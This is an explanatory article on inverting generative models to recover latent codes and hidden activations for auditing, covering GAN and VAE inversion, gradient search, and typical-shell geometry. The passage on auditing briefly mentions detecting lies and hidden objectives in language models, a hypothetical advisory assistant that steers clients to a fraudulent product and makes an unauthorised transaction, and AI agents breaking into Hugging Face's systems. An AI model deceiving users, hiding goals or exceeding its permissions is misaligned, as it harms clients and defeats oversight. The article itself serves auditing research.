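# Inverting generative models to recover latent codes and internal representations for auditing

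## What it means to invert a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of examples, such as photographs or text, and produces new items of the same kind. It computes each output from an input, such as a list of random numbers, a picture of pure noise, or a typed prompt. Inversion means starting with an output and looking for the input, or the numbers inside the model, that would account for it. Much of the early interest came from photo editing, because once a portrait's input numbers are known, small changes to them can make the face older or give it a smile. Auditors, who examine models for faults and dangers, are interested in inversion because they often have little besides a model's outputs.

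### Codes, generators and hidden states

In *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network* (2016), Creswell and Bharath trained a small model that generates images of handwritten digits. Its input is a vector of 100 random numbers. One layer turns these into 1,024 numbers, and the next turns those into 6,272, arranged as 128 grids of 7 by 7. Two more layers turn the grids into a single image of 28 by 28 pixels.

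The network that does all this is the generator, written G. Its input vector is the latent code, z, and the picture is G(z). The numbers that the network computes on the way are its activations, and the whole vector of them at one layer is a hidden state. In normal use nobody picks the code by hand. Software draws it at random from a fixed distribution, the prior, which is usually a standard Gaussian: each of the 100 numbers comes independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The generator's weights, the numbers that training has settled, stay the same from one picture to the next, so a given code always yields the same picture by way of the same activations. (Diffusion models, which start from an image of noise and remove the noise in steps, fit the same scheme. The starting noise is the latent code, and people often call it the seed.)

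*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) studies lie detection in four language models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model. When a user types "The parcel arrived on" into a chat model like this one, the software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model then computes one vector, called a hidden state, for every token position. From the last layer's vector at the last position, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. It might assign 0.3 to "time", 0.1 to "Tuesday" and almost 0 to "giraffe". The logarithms of these probabilities are called logprobs. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

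The language model makes a random choice at the end of each step, whereas all the randomness in the digit model comes at the start. Its closest equivalent to a latent code is the text it works from, which includes the prompt, any operator instructions hidden from the user, and the reply so far. The probability of such a text isn't described by a Gaussian, but the text and the weights together determine the hidden states, just as the code and the weights determine the digit.

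Xia, Zhang and colleagues, in *GAN Inversion* (2021), write the inversion problem for image generators in one line. Given a target image x, find the code

ẑ = argmin ℓ(G(z), x), taken over all codes z,

where ℓ is the reconstruction loss, a number for how far G(z) is from the target. It may compare the two pictures pixel by pixel, or compare features that some other network extracts from them.

The range of a generator is the set of all pictures that some code can produce. The digit model's codes have only 100 numbers, while its pictures have 784 pixels, so almost every conceivable 28-by-28 picture lies outside its range. For such a picture, inversion can at best find a code that produces something similar. Creswell and Bharath point out that one picture may also have several codes, particularly if the generator has collapsed, meaning that it produces much the same picture whatever the code.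 "The code behind this image" can therefore mean either a code that accounts for the image or the code that in fact produced it, and a low reconstruction loss establishes only the first.

### Why some generators come with an inverse

The digit model is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which is trained using two networks, a generator and a discriminator that estimates whether a given picture is real or generated. Each round of training adjusts the discriminator to make better estimates and the generator to make those estimates worse. The real photographs in the training set never receive codes, and Donahue, Darrell and Krähenbühl note in *Adversarial Feature Learning* (2016) that the framework includes no inverse mapping from pictures to codes. One can't simply run the generator's layers backwards either, because the digit generator replaces every negative number with zero after each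 hidden layer, which erases part of what the layer computed.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has the missing part. Kingma and Welling, in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), train two networks together: a decoder, which does the generator's job, and an encoder, which goes from a picture x to a code z. For each picture, training raises the quantity

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's output, a distribution over codes. In the standard version, the encoder gives a mean and a standard deviation for each element of the code. The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the picture from codes drawn from q. The second subtracts a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another), which grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from the prior p(z). Kingma and Welling show that the total is lower than the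 picture's true log probability by exactly the divergence between q(z|x) and the correct distribution over codes. This gap is not guaranteed to close, especially because the encoder can only express simple bell-shaped distributions, so a VAE's inverse is approximate. It also takes little computation because the same encoder is used for every picture, a strategy that *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) contrasts with older methods that fit each data point separately.

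Donahue and colleagues added an encoder to a GAN. Their discriminator receives pairs, either a real picture with the encoder's code for it or a random code with the generator's picture of it. Training pushes the encoder and generator to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable. They prove that at the optimum the encoder and generator invert each other almost everywhere. In their experiments, training did not reach this optimum, and the inversion was approximate and rarely exact.

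A worse problem for an auditor is that an encoder may overfit to its training examples, so a bad reconstruction may reflect a fault in the encoder when the generator is fine. Creswell and Bharath (2018) raise this objection in an extended paper under the same title. An encoder that has to train alongside the GAN also cannot be used on a model that someone else has already trained. They prefer to search for the code directly, starting from a random one and adjusting it step by step to reduce the loss. According to Xia and colleagues, learned encoders are fast but tend to lose details, sometimes including the identity of a face, while direct search reconstructs better but takes much more computation. Hybrid methods use an encoder to supply the starting point for a search.

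### What an auditor may want from it

An auditor may want to recover the latent code that produced an output, the activations the model computed while producing it, or knowledge stored in the weights that ordinary sampling does not reveal. These three are easy to confuse, and recovering one does not recover the others.

Recovered codes are useful partly because the details they fail to reproduce can reveal gaps in what the model represents. Creswell and Bharath inverted GANs that they had trained on about 50,000 pictures of shoes. When the target was a red shoe with laces, the recovered code produced a red shoe without laces, and they concluded that the model's representation does not distinguish the two. That conclusion is reasonable, but the same error could occur if the search for the code stopped at a poor solution.

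Activations are useful for auditing because they bear on how a model arrived at an answer. Goyal and colleagues, for instance, train small networks called probes to separate lies from honest replies, and some of their probes read the hidden layers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), rank the evidence that an AI system leaves by how fast it decays. They put activations first, since the hardware may overwrite them within a single request, and call recovering them afterwards "largely aspirational". Second is the assembled text that the model worked from, which is usually lost unless somebody logged it. Their running example is an invented assistant at a financial advisory firm that steers clients towards a fraudulent product for several weeks and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. A regulator who investigates later has the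 harmful outputs and whatever the firm hands over. If the regulator could work out the lost input from those outputs and run it through the same weights, this would reproduce the activations. Both the input and the weights are necessary, and in this example the provider has already updated the model.

Dormant knowledge is different again because there may be no particular output to start from. Casper, Kolt and colleagues, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), argue that a model can hold harmful capabilities that ordinary queries do not bring out but that fine-tuning, or brief further training, can reveal. Goyal and colleagues recount an auditing game in which a team with a language model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model missed it. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data,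 the result does not show how much the weights alone helped. Inversion is relevant to dormant knowledge because a search over codes can reach codes that the prior almost never samples, and so can find outputs that would not appear in millions of ordinary samples. It is harder to tell whether such an output was in the model all along or was constructed by the search.

### Two practices with similar names

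Most work on "model inversion" is about privacy attacks, not about inverting generative models. The attacker typically targets a classifier, which takes a picture or a record and returns a label, and tries to recover the private data used to train it. In an early case study, an attacker could learn genomic information about individuals from linear models used in personalised medicine. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, then developed attacks that exploit the confidence values a classifier returns with its labels. These attacks recovered recognisable faces, according to *Robust Privacy* (2026).

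Model inversion attacks are easy to confuse with inverting a generative model because some of them use a GAN as a tool. In *The Secret Revealer*, the attacker trains a GAN on public data and uses it to guide the reconstruction of faces from a face-recognition classifier. Such an attack may well involve a search over latent codes, but the attacker uses the GAN only to keep the reconstructions looking like faces and isn't trying to learn about the GAN itself.

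The term "inversion" is also used more loosely now. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists prompt-guided methods and the decoding of intermediate embeddings under model inversion attacks, alongside the reconstruction of training data. Classifying methods by what they recover is safer. Training-data reconstruction tries to recover data the model learned from, while inverting a generator tries to recover the input to one run, which may not resemble anything in the training set.

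Feature inversion takes a given layer's activations and produces an image that matches them. Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, in *FeatInv* (2025), did this for three image classifiers. For one of them, ResNet50, the activations form a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell. A diffusion model conditioned on such a grid generates a natural-looking image that should produce similar activations in the classifier. In tests on 10,000 images per classifier, the classifier's top label for the original image was among its top five for the generated image in 87 to 95 per cent of cases. The activations agreed less closely, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.40 to 0.61, where 1 would mean vectors pointing the same way. Neukirch and colleagues state that they do not aim to recover the exact original. The main limitation for an auditor of a deployed model is that feature inversion needs the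 activations, which the auditor usually lacks.

### What each level of access supplies

How much inversion can recover depends on what the model's owner provides. The levels below are cumulative, as in the framework of Goyal and colleagues. The labels in the last column follow Casper and colleagues and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

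| Access level | What it supplies | Common label |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The images or reply text that the model returns for inputs the auditor submits | Black-box |
| Output probabilities | In addition, the logprobs of possible next tokens (language models only) | Grey-box |
| Hidden states | In addition, activations at one or more layers, usually starting from the last | Grey-box |
| Weights | In addition, the parameters themselves, and so gradients, fine-tuning, and every activation for any input the auditor has | White-box |

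Training data, documentation and source code are outside this ladder, and Casper and colleagues call access to them "outside-the-box". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits should have at least black-box access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as typical of current third-party evaluations. Some investigators get less access than this. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working at OpenAI's offices for six days, and they could not query the main model involved.

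The access in the bottom row of the table is not enough to reconstruct a past incident, because weights hold no record of any particular run. An auditor with the digit generator's weights can compute all 1,024 and all 6,272 activations for any code, but only if they have the code. With only the outputs, they might work out the code but could not compute the activations from it. Even a perfect reconstruction of the picture could come with the wrong activations, since two codes that give the same picture may produce different activations along the way. The auditor therefore needs to know whether the code can be found and whether finding it reveals the model's internal state.

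## Searching for a latent code by gradient descent

The usual way to find a code is to guess one and improve the guess repeatedly. This requires the white-box access in the last row of the table above, meaning the generator's weights or at least software that can compute derivatives through them. Given a target picture x, the search works as follows.

1. Draw a starting code z at random from the prior.
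2. Run the generator to get the picture G(z).
3. Compute the reconstruction loss ℓ(G(z), x).
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z. This is a vector whose entries give the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the code increases.
5. Move the code a short way against the gradient: z ← z − η∇ℓ, where η is the learning rate.
6. Return to step 2. Stop when the loss is low enough or no longer falls, or after a set number of rounds.

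Step 4 uses backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks. It applies the chain rule one layer at a time, from the picture back to the code. Unlike training, inversion uses the resulting gradient to change the code and keeps the weights fixed.

Suppose a toy generator doubles a single number, the target is 6, and the search starts at z = 1. The output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the code to 2.6. A second step moves it to 2.92, close to the right answer of 3. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step moves the code to 5.8, which is further from 3 than the starting point, and each later step overshoots by more.

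### Starting, stepping and stopping

The toy loss has one lowest point, but a real generator's loss can have many local minima, codes from which every small move raises the loss although a better code exists elsewhere. The result therefore depends on the starting code, so it is common to search from several random codes and keep the best result. According to *Deep Compressed Sensing* (2019), finding a good code typically takes hundreds or thousands of steps and several restarts. Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019) report in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* that the search takes several minutes on average for a single handwritten digit.

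Creswell and Bharath used a learning rate of 0.01 with RMSprop, a version of gradient descent that scales each component's step according to the size of its recent gradients. They searched for many codes at once by adding up the losses for a batch of pictures. Each code affects only its own picture, so the other losses contribute nothing to its gradient. When the prior was uniform, they clipped each code to the permitted range after every update. When it was Gaussian, they added a small penalty for improbable codes, because the search can otherwise drift to codes that would rarely be drawn from the prior. The penalty did not always make reconstructions more faithful, but it helped keep reconstructed shoes recognizable.

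Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017) point out in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* that the final loss provides a check on the search. Squared error can't fall below zero, so a better search could reduce the loss by at most its current value. If the target is an exact copy of a generator output, a loss of zero is possible, and a search that ends well above zero has failed. For an ordinary photograph, nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so the final loss can't show whether the search has failed.

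Creswell and Bharath used their method to compare generators by the mean squared error left after inverting test photographs. For celebrity faces, the error was 0.118 for an ordinary GAN, 0.109 for one trained with added noise, and 0.042 for a Wasserstein GAN, a variant that is less prone to collapse. All three failed on faces in profile. Creswell and Bharath took a high error to mean that the generator does not represent part of the data. That is a fair reading if the search works equally well on all three generators. Testing the search on pictures whose codes are known would show whether it does.

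### Recovering known codes

Lipton and Tripathi (2017), in *Precise Recovery of Latent Vectors from Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested code recovery on a DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN whose codes consist of 100 numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. In each of 1,000 trials, they generated a picture from a known code, then tried to recover that code starting from a new random one. They minimised the squared pixel error over 100,000 updates while lowering the learning rate. They measured success by the squared distance between the true and recovered codes, divided by 100. At their strictest threshold, 0.0001, a typical component is off by no more than about 0.01.

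Plain gradient descent met this threshold in 98 per cent of trials. Standard clipping, which resets any component above 1 to 1 and any below −1 to −1, raised the figure to 98.4 per cent. Lipton and Tripathi noticed that some components in the failed codes had stuck at exactly −1 or 1, values that a uniform draw almost never gives. They therefore used stochastic clipping, which replaces an out-of-range component with a fresh random value from within the range. This restarts the search for that component while keeping the progress made on the other 99. They recovered all 1,000 codes with this method, but acknowledge that it can't help a search that settles in a local minimum inside the range.

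They also added random noise to the pictures before searching. The error in the recovered codes stayed low and grew roughly in proportion to the noise, even when the noise had a standard deviation of about 40 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. This gives an auditor only limited reassurance, because noise that is independent across pixels tends to average out over a whole picture, while cropping or heavy compression alters many pixels together.

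All the targets in the main test were the generator's own outputs, so a code that reproduced each one exactly always existed. Lipton and Tripathi also ran 1,000 searches on a picture that the generator had not made, and the recovered codes were nearly identical. However, agreement between searches is weaker evidence than a match with a known code, and it does not prove that the answer is unique.

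Lipton and Tripathi's near-perfect recovery rate did not carry over to a generator with a Gaussian prior. In *Generalized Latent Variable Recovery for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Egan, Zhang and Shen (2018) trained a DCGAN on photographs of food and tried to recover 100 known codes, using 20,000 steps for each. A Gaussian has no bounds at which to clip, so they redrew components at random, with larger components more likely to be redrawn. In their best version, a component that stays at 2 has a 50% chance of being redrawn during the run. The table gives the percentage of codes recovered to within each threshold, with the uniform rows from Lipton and Tripathi and the Gaussian rows from Egan and colleagues.

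| Prior and method | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no clipping | 98 | 98.6 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Uniform, standard clipping | 98.4 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Uniform, stochastic clipping | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gaussian, no redrawing | 0 | 0 | 6 | 41 |
| Gaussian, best redrawing rule | 9 | 19 | 47 | 91 |

Uniform priors may be easier, as Egan and colleagues suspect, but the experiments also differ in training data and number of steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prior. With a Gaussian prior, redrawing components beyond 2 or −2 will sometimes discard a correct value, because about five components in a 100-number code do lie outside that range. Most current generators use Gaussian codes, so the lower rows of the table are probably the better guide to what an auditor could expect from a simple search.

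### Why squared error favours blurry pictures

For a picture the generator made, any sensible loss is lowest at the true code. The choice of loss matters more for a photograph outside the generator's range, because it determines which imperfect reconstruction the search settles on. With squared pixel error, the search tends to settle on a blurry one. Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot (2020), in *Controlling Generative Models with Continuous Factors of Variations*, explain the blur by breaking pictures down into waves of different frequencies.

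The Fourier transform expresses a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light to fine texture. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its contrast, and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. The squared error between two pictures is the sum of the errors of their waves. If a wave has magnitude r and phase θ in the target, and r̂ and θ̂ in the reconstruction, its contribution is

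r̂² + r² − 2r̂r cos(θ̂ − θ).

BigGAN, the generator that Plumerault and colleagues studied, has a code of 128 numbers, far too few to specify where every blade of grass lies in a photograph of a lawn. They therefore treat the phases of the fine waves as random. The cosine then averages to zero, which leaves an average error of r̂² + r². The search can't change r, so it can reduce this error only by making r̂ smaller, which removes the texture. With r = 1, grass that has the right contrast but misplaced blades has an average error of 2, while a flat green patch has an error of 1.

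Their answer is to blur the difference between the two pictures before squaring it:

ℓ(I₁, I₂) = ‖(I₁ − I₂) ∗ σ‖²,

where ∗ σ stands for blurring with a Gaussian filter, typically with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Fine texture then counts for little, and the search is free to choose a code that produces grass. They took one photograph from each of the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and allowed 3,000 steps for each. To judge the results they used LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference based on a neural network's features, on which lower is better. The average was 0.52 with the blurred loss, 0.57 with squared error and 0.58 with a loss based on structural similarity. This is a modest gain, given that scores for individual photographs varied with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.14. The blurred loss also hardly checks the texture against the target,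 so fine detail in such a reconstruction says more about the generator's habits than about the photograph.

A perceptual loss compares images by the features a second network extracts from them, instead of by their pixels. Bayat, Khazaie and Mohsenzadeh (*Inverse mapping of face GANs*, 2020) trained encoders to recover codes from generated faces, with and without a loss based on 21 layers of a face-recognition network. The perceptual loss raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy (higher is better), from 11.1 to 16.3 decibels.

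A perceptual loss requires running the second network and differentiating through it at every step of a descent search. Creswell and Bharath make the more basic objection that a search meant to show what a GAN represents must not bring in information from another trained network. A feature network that did not detect shoelaces, for instance, would give a low loss to a shoe without them and hide the gap that Creswell and Bharath found with a pixel loss. They add that features learned from natural photographs are likely to fail on other material, such as handwritten characters.

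### When the gradient gives no direction

Even with a good loss, a search can become very slow far from the answer. Plumerault and colleagues imagine a perfect generator that draws a small white circle on a black background, with a code of two numbers for the circle's position. Suppose the current circle is on the left and the target circle is on the right. As long as the two do not overlap, moving the current circle slightly does not change the squared error, so the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction to follow.

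Real generators have a milder form of this problem. Their range is a curved surface in the space of all possible pictures. The straight line from a dog on the left to the same dog on the right passes through pictures of two half-transparent dogs, which the generator can't produce. The pixel gradient points along that line. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code keeps only the part of the pixel gradient that lies along the surface, where the generator can change its picture. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) derives the same projection for privacy attacks that search a generator's codes. If the line leaves the surface at nearly a right angle, almost none of the gradient remains. Plumerault and colleagues found this for large shifts and rotations, and to a lesser extent for changes of scale. Changes of brightness don't cause the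 problem because they follow a straight line in pixel space.

They deal with it by moving the target in small steps. To find the code for a dog shifted to the right, they first shift the original picture a little, search for its code, and use the result as the start of the next search. They typically divide a transformation into ten steps, then discard the 10% of codes with the largest reconstruction errors. They give only one worked example as evidence that this speeds up the search. The method starts from a picture whose code is already known, so it is useful for exploring variations near a known output but not for tracing a picture of unknown origin.

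The hybrid of encoder and search mentioned earlier is more suitable for an unfamiliar picture. *Generative Visual Manipulation on the Natural Image Manifold* (2016) describes it for photo editing. Gradient descent can correct the encoder's mistakes, although a bad guess may still lead the search to a poor local minimum. *HairLRM* (2026) uses the same technique to model hair in three dimensions and describes the starting code as crucial, especially for inputs unlike the training data. It runs the encoder and the search once, feeds the resulting strands back into the encoder for a better guess, and searches again. ReStyle, a method for the StyleGAN family that *Quantum-Assisted Generative Anomaly Detection* (2026) summarises, repeats only the encoder, which predicts a correction to the code on each pass. A similar picture can also provide the starting point. For a damaged image, *Retrieval-Augmented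 Initialization with Dual-Guided Inversion for Flow-Based Inverse Problem Solvers* (2026) retrieves a clean image that resembles it and inverts that first.

### Inverting one layer at a time

The main alternative to gradient descent through the whole network is to invert the layers one at a time, starting from the picture. Lei and colleagues consider generators in which each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds constants and replaces negative results with zero. Each positive output gives an equation for the layer's input, while each zero gives an inequality, because the value before replacement must have been zero or less. Linear programming finds an input that satisfies all of these constraints. That input becomes the target output for the preceding layer.

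For a single layer, the procedure is exact and fast. With several layers, the zeros may leave a whole region of possible inputs, and the program may pick one that the earlier layers could never have produced. Lei and colleagues prove that for a four-layer network, deciding whether any code reproduces a given output is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They also find that if the weights are random and each layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before, roughly half of the outputs are positive, which with high probability gives enough equations to determine the input uniquely. Actual generators often break these conditions. For example, the digit generator described earlier narrows at the end, from 6,272 activations to 784 pixels.

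Aberdam, Simon and Elad (2020), in *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?*, relax the conditions by counting only the nonzero activations. They tested their method, Latent-Pursuit, on a trained digit generator with layers of 20, 128, 392 and 784 numbers. It did almost as well as an oracle given the positions of the zero activations in advance. Gradient descent did much worse and in many trials failed to reproduce the picture at all. All 512 trials took about 75 seconds with Latent-Pursuit and 30 with gradient descent. Each descent run had 10,000 steps, a tenth as many as Lipton and Tripathi used, and some of the failed runs might have succeeded with restarts.

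The ranking reversed in a test on random networks whose hidden layer was much larger than the picture. The layer-wise methods failed because the pixels alone did not determine the hidden layer. Gradient descent succeeded because it only has to find the code, which is much smaller. When the hidden layer was too small to determine the code, no method recovered the code, but the layer-wise methods still recovered the hidden layer correctly. That might be enough for an auditor who wants activations. The experiments cover only small, fully connected networks, so it is unclear whether the approach would work on a large modern generator.

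### Current practice

Most of these results come from small GANs built between 2016 and 2020, and larger ones are harder to search. Plumerault and colleagues found that the methods of Creswell and Bharath and of Lipton and Tripathi failed on ImageNet. Bayat and colleagues tried descent on a 15-layer face generator, where 200 steps took about 1,140 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for their better encoder. They call the encoder's loss of quality negligible, but its signal-to-noise ratio was 2.1 decibels lower than descent's, which means about 60 per cent more squared error. Two hundred steps is also a very short run, since they report that some faces need up to 100,000.

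Recent comparisons show the same trade-off between speed and accuracy. *WarpGAN* (2025), a paper on 3D face GANs, reports 43.7 seconds for a standard optimisation method and 0.05 seconds for a standard encoder. The optimisation method scored somewhat better on LPIPS, but the two preserved a person's identity about equally well in one test. *Towards geological inference with process-based and deep generative modeling, part 2* (2025) still uses gradient descent to invert a GAN that generates river deposits, and tests it on 300 of the GAN's own samples. The study also uses pivotal tuning, which adjusts the generator's weights to fit the target more closely. An auditor would have to avoid this, because the altered generator is no longer the model under examination.

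The basic loop also works when the target is not a picture. *Readout Representation* (2025) uses it to find inputs that reproduce a given set of hidden features in another network. It avoids using pretrained GANs and diffusion models to generate candidate pictures, because their training data could bias the result. Creswell and Bharath had a similar concern about perceptual losses.

Diffusion models and their relatives have largely replaced GANs, but they are hard to invert because every update to the starting noise has to account for all the denoising steps, each of which runs a large network. *FlowOpt* (2025) inverts FLUX, a text-to-image model, by starting from the result of a faster inversion method and improving it over repeated passes through the full denoising process. With ten steps per pass, a limit of 240 network evaluations allows 22 rounds of improvement. Exact backpropagation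 would also require storing the intermediate results of every step. *InpaintSLat* (2026) rules this out for its three-dimensional models because it would take too much memory. It instead approximates the gradient from a single denoising step and relies on later rounds to correct the error.

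## Why the search drifts to codes the model would not sample

A search can reach a low reconstruction loss and still end at a code that the model would almost never receive in normal use. Plumerault and colleagues write that if nothing limits the code, the search ends in regions of low prior likelihood and produces an unrealistic picture. They illustrate this with one target picture, reconstructed using three losses, with and without a limit on the code's length. Without the limit, their blurred loss produced visible artifacts. One picture can't show how often this happens, but there are good reasons to expect it.

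### How a small gain in fit can require an extreme code

The loss ℓ(G(z), x) depends on the code only through the picture, so two codes that give equally good pictures have the same loss, even if the prior often produces one and almost never produces the other. The generator doesn't keep the search in the region the prior usually samples either, because it turns any vector of the right dimension into a picture. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which searches for images that strongly activate chosen features of a diffusion model, describes what happens with one kind of decoder. Most of the values that decoder received in training lay between −3 and 3, and values outside that range still decode to an image, but it is oversaturated and overexposed.

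A linear example shows why a search would go so far out. Suppose the search has matched everything in the target except a detail that the generator can't quite produce, which leaves an error of 1 in the output. Suppose only one direction in code space reduces this error, and it changes the output by just 0.05 per unit. The search must then reach a coordinate of 1/0.05 = 20 to remove the error. A standard Gaussian produces a value that far from zero with a probability below 10⁻⁸⁸. If the direction changed the output by 1 per unit, a coordinate of 1 would be enough, and such values are common.

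Gradient descent approaches the extreme value gradually. With squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes 0.05 per cent of the remaining error. The coordinate is about 1 after 100 steps, 7.9 after 1,000 and 19.9 after 10,000. The loss keeps falling, so a longer search appears to do better even though the code becomes less plausible.

*InpaintSLat* reports this pattern in a three-dimensional generator. It adjusts the starting noise so that one part of an object stays as it was, while the model generates the rest from a prompt. As the search continues, the noise stops resembling a Gaussian sample. The preserved part remains accurate, but the generated part becomes more distorted with every round. The reconstruction loss doesn't measure this distortion because it covers only the preserved part.

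Real generators have much weaker directions than the one in the example. In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, Wang and Ponce (2021) examined seven GANs, including DCGAN and BigGAN. They computed a matrix at each of 100 to 1,000 random codes per model. Its eigenvalues give the squared rate at which the picture changes along different directions. The eigenvalues spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude, so the rates differed by a factor of roughly 300 to 100,000. More than half of the people in their perceptual study saw no change when the code moved along the weakest directions. These directions were similar from one random code to another, which suggests that a search can travel a long way along one of them before the picture changes much. However, the measurements cover ordinary codes and may not hold for extreme ones.

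Training seems to create this imbalance early. *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?* (2018) reports that the generator's matrix of derivatives usually becomes ill-conditioned soon after training begins, meaning it stretches some directions far more than others. After that, the imbalance may level off, shrink or keep growing.

Generators that work in many steps can compound the problem. *P-Flow* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies flow-matching models, which turn noise into a picture by following a learned velocity in small steps. The derivative of the whole process is the product of the derivatives of its steps. If every step stretches one direction 10 per cent more than another, then after 50 steps the first has been stretched 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as much as the second. *P-Flow* proves that the imbalance can grow rapidly when the strong directions of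 successive steps line up. How closely they line up in a particular model has to be measured.

### The typical length of a code

To judge whether a recovered code is extreme, an auditor needs to know how long ordinary codes are. The length, or norm, of a code is

‖z‖ = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²).

Under a standard Gaussian prior, each squared term has mean 1 and variance 2. The sum of d independent terms therefore has mean d and variance 2d, so its standard deviation is √(2d). Near the value d, a change of one unit in the sum changes its square root by about 1/(2√d). The standard deviation of the norm is therefore about

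√(2d) / (2√d) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71,

whatever the value of d, and its variance is about 1/2. The mean norm follows from this. A variance equals the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, so 1/2 ≈ d − (E‖z‖)², which gives E‖z‖ ≈ √(d − 1/2).

*Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact mean norm as √2 Γ((d+1)/2)/Γ(d/2), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The approximation is already close for a code of 16 numbers, at 3.937 against an exact 3.938. The table shows how the norm behaves as codes get larger.

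| Numbers in the code | Mean norm | Standard deviation | Standard deviation relative to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.66 | 52% |
| 16 | 3.94 | 0.70 | 18% |
| 32 | 5.61 | 0.70 | 13% |
| 128 | 11.29 | 0.71 | 6.3% |
| 16,384 | 128.00 | 0.71 | 0.55% |

Nearly all sampled codes with d dimensions thus lie in a thin layer about √d from the origin, called the typical shell. As d grows, the variance of the norm tends to 1/2, so the layer becomes thin only relative to its radius. Plumerault and colleagues write that the variance tends to 0, but this error doesn't affect their method, which only needs the norm to be close to √d.

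A BigGAN code has 128 numbers. A code of norm 15 is about 5 standard deviations longer than average, and fewer than one random code in a million is that long. If one coordinate is 20, as in the linear example, and the others are typical, the norm is about 23, which is more than 16 standard deviations above the average.

Checking the norm can miss smaller departures, though. A single coordinate of 5 raises the expected norm from 11.3 to only 12.3, well within the normal range, although a given Gaussian coordinate reaches that size less than once in a million draws. A code in which all 128 numbers equal 1 has a norm of exactly √128, yet no random draw would look like it. An auditor can therefore reject a code for an unusual norm, but a typical norm doesn't show that the code is a plausible sample.

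The decoded image may depend little on the norm, or length, of the latent vectors. Meral and colleagues tested three decoders that turn grids of short vectors into images. For two of them, they replaced every vector's length with a single average and kept its direction. The decoded images barely changed, with an LPIPS difference of 0.04 to 0.08. Replacing the direction and keeping the length gave 0.88 to 0.93. When a decoder is this insensitive to length, the reconstruction loss does little to keep a search at the right length. However, the substituted lengths were all ordinary, so the experiment doesn't show how extreme lengths would affect the image.

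### High density does not make a code typical

The logarithm of the Gaussian density at a code is −‖z‖²/2 plus a constant. At norm 15 it is (225 − 128)/2 = 48.5 nats lower than at norm √128 (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). The density is therefore about 10²¹ times lower, but a few random codes in ten million still have a norm of at least 15 because there is much more space at the larger radius. The surface of a sphere in 128 dimensions grows as the 127th power of its radius, which offsets about 36 of the 48.5 nats.

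The probability density is highest at the origin, where the log-density is 64 nats higher than at a norm of √128. But the region near the origin has so little volume that the chance of a random code having a norm below 1 is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian distribution over pictures, centred on a uniform grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but samples never resemble it because random variation in so many pixels adds up to a visible departure from grey.

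The same paper uses a standard definition of the typical set from information theory. An outcome's information content is the negative logarithm of its probability or density, and the typical set contains the outcomes whose information content is close to the average. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, information content equals its average where ‖z‖² = d, so the typical set is the shell around radius √d. The origin is outside the shell because its information content is too low.

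*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) applies this to detecting unusual inputs. The origin's log-density exceeds that of most samples by an amount that grows in proportion to d, so a detector that flags only low-density points would miss it. Testing for typicality would catch it, but the typical set is hard to define for distributions more complex than a Gaussian. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) uses the same geometry to explain why models often assign low likelihood to ordinary examples.

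A search can also drift too far inwards. A penalty for improbable codes, such as the one Creswell and Bharath used, favours high density and so pulls the code towards the origin. If that pull is too strong, the code ends up well inside the shell. This would hardly matter in a code of two numbers. Davidson, Falorsi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Hyperspherical Variational Auto-Encoders* that a low-dimensional Gaussian concentrates around its centre, whereas a high-dimensional one resembles a soap bubble.

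### Generated pictures and photographs

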